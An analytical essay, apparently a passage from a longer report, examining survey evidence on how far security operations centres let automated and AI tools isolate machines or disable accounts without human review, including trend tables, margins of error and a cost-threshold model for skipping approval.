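Darktrace may be right that executives overestimate their AI. In a 2025 survey by the security company Exabeam, 71% of executives but only 22% of analysts said AI had significantly improved productivity, according to Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners*. Riverbed's results also suggest this, because technical specialists favoured human supervision more than leaders did and rated their organization's data lower.

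However, Darktrace didn't report comparing executives and analysts at the same company, so some of the difference could come from differences between their companies. An executive may also know things that an analyst doesn't, such as a contract that lets an outside provider's software isolate computers at night. Among threat analysts, 4% weren't sure how much autonomy AI had, compared with 0% of CISOs.

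CISOs and analysts disagree much more about whether AI acts at all. Just 5% of CISOs said it only makes recommendations, compared with 27% of analysts. The two groups could be describing the same product. If software suggests isolating a laptop and the analyst opens another tool to do it, the analyst would call that a recommendation. A CISO who has seen only the monthly report might call it AI acting with approval.

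SANS found a similar gap on a question about governance. Half of the leaders said they had a formal AI risk management program, compared with 36% of practitioners. Bromiley calls this a real difference in perception because both groups answered an identically worded question. But SANS surveyed only 57 leaders, separately from the practitioners, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points for the leaders. Bromiley also doesn't say whether the two groups worked for the same organizations, so the gap could reflect the small sample or differences between their employers.

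### The missing details

None of the six surveys asked about all three things: which action software may take, on which kind of system, and whether a person reviews the case first. Tines came closest to asking about specific actions, but it put isolating a host and disabling an account into one category. Darktrace asked about review but had respondents choose a single level for the whole SOC. If a SOC lets AI quarantine emails without approval but requires approval for everything else, it should choose "high" under a literal reading, because AI takes "some" actions independently. Many people would reasonably choose "medium" because it describes most of what they do.

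In the Cisco survey, only 24% of respondents were comfortable with AI acting on the network with no human oversight, but Desmond reports that 82% would let it make some categories of changes to live networks on its own. At least 58% must therefore have accepted autonomy for particular changes while being uncomfortable with it in general. A survey with only the general question would have recorded them as opponents.

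Bromiley's survey did ask about separate tasks. Respondents selected the ones in which they were confident in AI's decisions without human involvement:

- threat classification, 49%
- vulnerability prioritization, 40%
- incident response, 37%
- alert triage, 37%
- confirming that a threat is real, 30%
- judging unusual behaviour, 29%

Bromiley told Help Net Security that this matches the tools' strengths, since they handle structured problems better than new ones that depend on context. His explanation fits the top and bottom of the list but not the middle. Incident response scored as high as sorting alerts and higher than confirming a threat, even though it includes isolating computers and disabling accounts. At least 7% of respondents were confident in AI's response to a threat but not in its ability to tell whether the threat was real. Many of them probably weren't thinking of specific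 actions such as taking a laptop offline.

A more useful question would describe a case: "At 2 a.m., your security software flags an attack on an employee's laptop. Does it isolate the laptop before anyone reviews the alert?" Researchers could repeat the question for a domain controller, an ordinary user account and the account that runs payments, and also ask what happens if nobody responds to an approval request. An organization that kept Zeltser's matrix could copy most of the answers from it.

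Many organizations couldn't say how often their software is wrong. In Bromiley's survey, only 25% tracked the share of real threats that AI caught, and 17% formally tracked its false-positive rate. Pogorelec reports that 51% of respondents to Riverbed's survey said they lacked enough oversight of how well their AI agents perform. A SOC that doesn't know how well its automation performs has little basis for deciding whether to delegate more actions to it.

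## Whether the line has moved

A single survey can't show change over time, and comparing two different surveys can suggest a change that never happened. In SANS Institute's *Endpoint Protection and Response* (2018), 45% of respondents reported using fully automated response processes. A year later, only 5% of respondents to another SANS survey rated their security automation as high. Organizations almost certainly didn't switch off most of their automation in between. SANS asked different people different questions, and a "fully automated response" could be as ordinary as antivirus software removing a file.

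Surveys that repeat a question are better evidence. SANS has run three useful series, covering 2018–2019, 2019–2021 and 2024–2025, but even their results need careful interpretation because the mix of respondents changed from year to year.

### Blocking addresses and removing files, 2018–2019

The oldest series is also the only one that covers individual actions. SANS gave respondents a list of ways to clean up after an incident and asked whether they did each one manually, with automated systems, or with a combination of both. Bromiley (2019), in *SANS 2019 Incident Response (IR) Survey*, compares three of the manual shares with those from the year before:

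| Action | Manual in 2018 | Manual in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the addresses attackers use to control infected machines | 46% | 35% |
| Removing rogue files from an infected machine | 46% | 52% |
| Updating policies and rules after an investigation | 52% | 58% |

The pattern makes sense because blocking an outside address is among the safest actions to automate. The rogue files that people removed by hand were probably the ones antivirus software had missed.

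But the samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. Bromiley doesn't say how many people answered in 2019, but the percentages fit a group of about 89 (the smallest, 1.1%, would be one person). With 89 answers, the margin of error on the change in blocking would be about 11 percentage points even if all 452 people in the 2018 survey had answered the question, and wider if fewer did. The 11-point fall is therefore borderline, and the two 6-point rises could easily be chance.

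A fall in manual blocking doesn't show how much blocking now happens without review. Some organizations that stopped blocking only by hand may have moved to "both" manual and automated blocking, and an automated block can still wait for an analyst's approval.

### Automation levels, 2019–2021

The second series, on the overall level of security automation, begins with the *2019 SANS Automation & Integration Survey* (Filkins, 2019), followed by the *2020 SANS Automation and Integration Survey* (Murdoch, 2020) and the *SANS 2021 Automation and Integration Survey* (Filkins and Bromiley, 2021).

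| Level of automation | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 5% | 1% |
| Low | 46% | 44% | 16% |
| Medium | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| High | 5% | 9% | 34% |
| Respondents | 218 | 520 | about 500, judging by where they were based |
| Sponsor | ThreatConnect | DomainTools | Swimlane |

Murdoch defines low automation as handling a single task, such as a lookup, and medium automation as supporting people's decisions, for example by gathering data from several systems. At the high level, systems act on their own and report the results. This level is the closest to unreviewed action, but it could describe either software that investigates alerts or software that isolates computers.

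The increase in automation from 2019 to 2020 is modest and believable. The fall in organizations with no automation is larger than chance would normally produce, while the rise in those with high automation is about the most that chance would normally produce. The share of managers among the respondents also fell by five points, to 22%, which should have lowered the reported level of automation, since managers tend to report more of it than analysts do.

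The jump in 2021 is much harder to believe. High automation nearly quadrupled in a year, which is far too large to be sampling error. Filkins and Bromiley suggest that the pandemic sped up automation projects, but their survey only weakly supports this. About 32% of respondents said the pandemic had accelerated their plans, while 43% said it had slowed them and 6% said it had stopped them.

A change in who answered the survey is a better explanation. In 2020, the four largest groups of respondents included security analysts, security managers and security architects. In 2021, they were business managers, security analysts, IT managers and auditors. More than 40% of the 2020 respondents couldn't say how much of the security budget went to automation, compared with 9% in 2021. Filkins and Bromiley take this as a sign that organizations understood automation better, but business managers would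 probably know the budget anyway. They would also be less likely to know whether an analyst still approved each isolation.

SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) supports this explanation. It asked leaders a separate set of questions for the first time, and found that they and practitioners reached fundamentally different conclusions about how well their SOCs worked. A survey whose mix of leaders and practitioners shifts between editions can therefore report a large change even if no SOC has changed.

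The ranking of activities by how automated they are is more reliable than the levels, because a change in the sample is likely to shift all the levels in the same direction. In 2019, 27% of respondents reported high automation for detecting attacks, 11% for incident response and 7% for remediation. In both 2020 and 2021, high automation was more common for processing alerts than for incident response. Filkins warned in 2019 that automated remediation is too risky for some organizations, and suggested using automation to look up information, notify people and obtain approvals instead. Organizations may have automated more of everything by 2021, but they still automated the less disruptive work first.

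A vendor's yearly survey shows a similar trend. According to Digiworld's *ThreatQuotient publishes 2023 State of Cybersecurity Automation Adoption research report*, the share of respondents who automated alert triage rose from 18% in 2022 to 30% in 2023. ThreatQuotient sells software for managing threat intelligence, so it benefits from a rising number. But it also reported that every respondent had problems with automation. The top three problems included lack of trust in the results and bad decisions, such as blocking harmless websites.

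### Full automation, 2024–2025

The most recent series is the most relevant because SANS asked directly whether organizations had integrated automated response mechanisms into their operations "fully", "partially" or "not at all". Google Cloud sponsored the *SANS 2024 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2024), which had almost 400 respondents. Rapid7 sponsored the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), which had about 300. The 2025 figure is an estimate based on the 136 respondents headquartered in the United States, who made up 46% of the total.

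In 2024, 80% of organizations had integrated automated response, 64% partially and 16% fully. The total was almost the same in 2025, at 79%. The 2024 summary states that 64% were integrating automated response, but the main text makes clear that this figure covers only partial integration.

| Answer | 2024 | 2025 | Change, in points | Margin of error on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated response | 16% | 13% | −3 | ±5 |
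| Partially automated response | 64% | 66% | +2 | ±7 |
| No automated response | 15% | 15% | 0 | ±5 |
| Usually responds to confirmed threats within seconds | 8% | 3% | −5 | ±3 |
| Usually responds within hours | 33% | 38% | +5 | ±7 |

For full automation, the margin of error on the change is

1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 / 400 + 0.13 × 0.87 / 300) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percentage points. The true change could be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 2. These margins assume random samples in which everyone answered the question, so the real uncertainty is larger. SANS would need more than 1,000 respondents in each year before a fall of 3 points stood out from chance.

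There is no clear fall in full automation, but people have offered explanations for one. Lemon thinks the apparent fall probably reflects caution about false positives and disruption to the business. OPSWAT, which sells security products, presents the 13% under the heading "Full Automation Adoption Drops" and adds that only a fraction of organizations trust fully automated response. SANS asked organizations whether they had integrated it, not whether they trusted it. Even so, caution may well have increased, since the share of respondents who named false positives as a main challenge in detecting attacks rose from 64% to 73%.

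Security managers and directors were also among the four largest groups of respondents in 2024 but not in 2025. If managers report more automation than analysts, as they did in Darktrace's survey, this change alone could have lowered the figure by a point or two.

The comparison depends on which 2024 question is used. SANS also asked the same respondents how they currently responded to threats, and only 8% chose "fully automated response systems", while 68% chose semi-automated systems and 23% manual intervention. If this 8% is used for 2024 instead of the 16% from the other question, the 13% from 2025 looks like a rise in full automation.

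The share of respondents who reported responding within seconds fell by more than the margin of error, but the survey question also changed. In 2024, SANS asked how quickly organizations could "start scoping and containment". In 2025, it asked about the time "between initial detection and scoping/containment". A team whose software starts work within seconds but takes ten minutes to contain the attack could reasonably have given a different answer each year. Another possible explanation, which Lemon suggests, is that incidents have become more complex and teams need longer to check them before acting.

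The methods organizations used to automate their responses hardly changed either. Use of predefined playbooks rose from 74% to 76%, and use of machine learning from 35% to 36%. This is surprising given how heavily vendors were promoting AI at the time, though the 2025 report came out before several of the products described earlier, including Microsoft's automatic isolation.

SANS will present the next edition on December 9, 2026, according to SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 Detection and Response Survey Report* (2026). A third year of answers should make it easier to tell a trend from noise, if SANS has kept the question wording the same.

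### Plans run ahead of practice

Organizations have long said they are about to automate more. In Tines' 2026 survey, 91% of respondents planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. In Kai's survey, 45% of CISOs expected exposure management, the work of finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers use them, to be mostly machine-led within 18 months. It is too early to check these forecasts, but enough time has passed to check several older ones.

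About half of the respondents in *It's Awfully Noisy Out There* (Bromiley, 2018) planned to spend money on automating remediation in the next 12 months. The 2019 survey found less manual blocking but more manual removal of files, which is a mixed result at best. Part of the reason may be that automation takes time and resources as well as money. In the 2019 survey, 65% of respondents said the time and resources needed to evaluate and implement automation were a major hurdle, and 51% named the budget.

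Murdoch found in 2020 that 58% planned to automate key security or incident response processes within a year. In 2021, the figure was 85%. The 2021 results appear to show that the 2020 group carried out its plans, but they also include the implausible jump. Palo Alto Networks found in its own 2021 survey that many teams planned to automate more, but a lack of skills and confusion about where to begin held them up.

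Security Magazine published *80% of security leaders predict increase in cybersecurity automation* in 2023. Over the next two years, the SANS figures for automated response barely changed. Even so, the share of SANS respondents who expected the role of automation to increase significantly over the next few years rose from 36% in 2024 to 47% a year later.

Organizations may still have carried out their plans, since many were vague enough to fulfill without moving the line. A SOC that planned to "automate a key process" could do so by having software look up every suspicious address, while a person still approved every isolation. The SANS respondents who expected a significant increase "over the next few years" may also turn out to be right by 2028.

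The Tines forecast has the same weakness. A team whose AI only summarizes alerts today would be giving it more autonomy by letting it recommend actions. The 91% also represents only about 64 people. Kai's forecast is more specific, with a deadline of about December 2027, but it concerns fixing security weaknesses rather than containing attacks. Both companies could test their forecasts by repeating their questions about current practice. If 91% of teams do expand AI's autonomy in 2027, the share whose AI has autonomy on some decisions should rise well above the current 9%.

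### What faster attacks change

Vendors' main argument for expecting the line to move is that attackers have become too fast for human review. CrowdStrike, which sells software that detects and stops attacks, measures how long criminal intruders take to get from the first computer they control to another. According to its 2026 Global Threat Report, the average fell from 48 to 29 minutes between 2024 and 2025, and the fastest intruder in 2025 took 27 seconds. If an analyst takes half an hour to approve isolating the first computer, an intruder moving at the average speed will already have reached a second.

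A faster attack doesn't reduce the damage from a mistaken response. If software wrongly disables the account that runs payments, customers can't pay, whether real attackers need 29 minutes or 27 seconds. In the earlier threshold, C/(C + D), attack speed affects D, the extra damage from waiting for review, but not C, the damage from a wrongful action.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack on the payment system would do $400,000 of damage if nobody stopped it, at a steady rate from detection until the attack ended. Software can disable the account in 2 minutes, or in 20 if an analyst has to approve it. Disabling the account by mistake costs $300,000.

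| Time the attack takes to finish | Extra damage from waiting (D) | Act without review if the chance of a real attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $30,000 | 91% |
| 30 minutes | $240,000 | 56% |
| 10 minutes | $320,000 | 48% |
| 1 minute | $0 | never |

Faster attacks make the case for acting without review much stronger, unless the attack takes less than two minutes. At that speed, the automated response is also too late, so skipping the review risks a $300,000 mistake for no benefit. Only a defence that works before the damage starts, such as a firewall that blocks the connection, can help then.

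The table also shows that speed matters most for actions in the middle of the range. For an ordinary laptop, where a mistake costs about $200, the threshold is below 1% even for the four-hour attack, so the case for isolating it without review was already strong when attackers were slow. For the payment account, the threshold is still roughly 50% in the most favourable row. An organization worried about fast attackers could lower that threshold with a tested way to restore the account, or have somebody on duty who can approve the action in two minutes.

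Review is often only a small part of the delay. In the 2025 SANS survey, 38% of respondents said their organizations usually took hours to respond to a confirmed threat, and another 13% took a day or more. An analyst doesn't need hours to read one alert. Respondents named skill gaps (56%) and coordination between teams (55%) as challenges slightly more often than a lack of automation (52%). A company that takes three hours to find out who owns a server would gain little from skipping a five-minute approval, unless the software could act without knowing the owner, which is when mistakes do the most damage.

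Detection can take longer still. Lemon cites 2024 figures from Google in which attackers had at least ten days before anyone responded. This is consistent with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, because an intruder can reach a second computer within half an hour and then stay hidden for a week. If the SOC first notices the intruder on the tenth day, a 20-minute review adds about 0.1% to the time the intruder has had. But those 20 minutes could matter a great deal if the intruder has just started encrypting files. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for alerts that catch an attack in its first minutes or in its final, destructive stage.

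Organizations seem to feel pressure from faster attacks, but nothing in the 2025 SANS survey suggests that they have responded by removing people from the process. If faster attacks were already forcing them to give up review, response times should be getting shorter. Response times did improve slightly between 2018 and 2019, as the share of respondents who contained incidents within 24 hours of detection rose from 61% to 67%. But in the 2025 survey, fewer respondents reported responding within seconds than the year before, and more named response time as a challenge (53%, up from 45%).

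### Changed rules and changed defaults

The number of security actions taken without review can grow in two ways. An organization can change its own rules, for instance by removing the approval step from a playbook that isolates laptops. Or a vendor can change its product's defaults, and the organization may not make any decision about it.

The surveys mostly measure the first kind of change, and since 2024 they have found very little of it. The second kind is easier to document because vendors announce it. Microsoft has expanded what Defender does without approval several times since 2023. As a result, at a company that bought Defender in 2022 and has left the relevant settings alone, Defender now contains computers and user accounts by itself, even if the company's written policy still requires an analyst to approve every containment action.

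A security manager thinking only of the SOC's own playbooks could honestly answer "partially" in both SANS surveys, which would then record no change.

The SANS figures suggest that organizations rely more on vendors than they used to. The share using EDR software to respond to threats rose from 82% in 2024 to 89% in 2025, and the share getting detection rules from security vendors rose from 59% to 73%. Both increases are larger than sampling error would normally produce. Each gives vendors more influence over what happens when an alert arrives, but neither shows that the vendors' software acts without review.

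The distinction also affects how quickly the line could move back. An organization that removes an approval step usually has a reason, and someone who can restore the step if the change goes badly. When a vendor changes a default, the change affects thousands of customers at once, including some that would have refused it if asked. Customers can usually opt out or exclude some machines, but they first have to find out that the default has changed.

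Logs could separate the two kinds of movement. A SOC could count the computers that software isolated last month without review, and check whether its own playbook or the vendor's default triggered each isolation. If SANS had collected those counts since 2019, a change in who filled in the questionnaire would have mattered much less.
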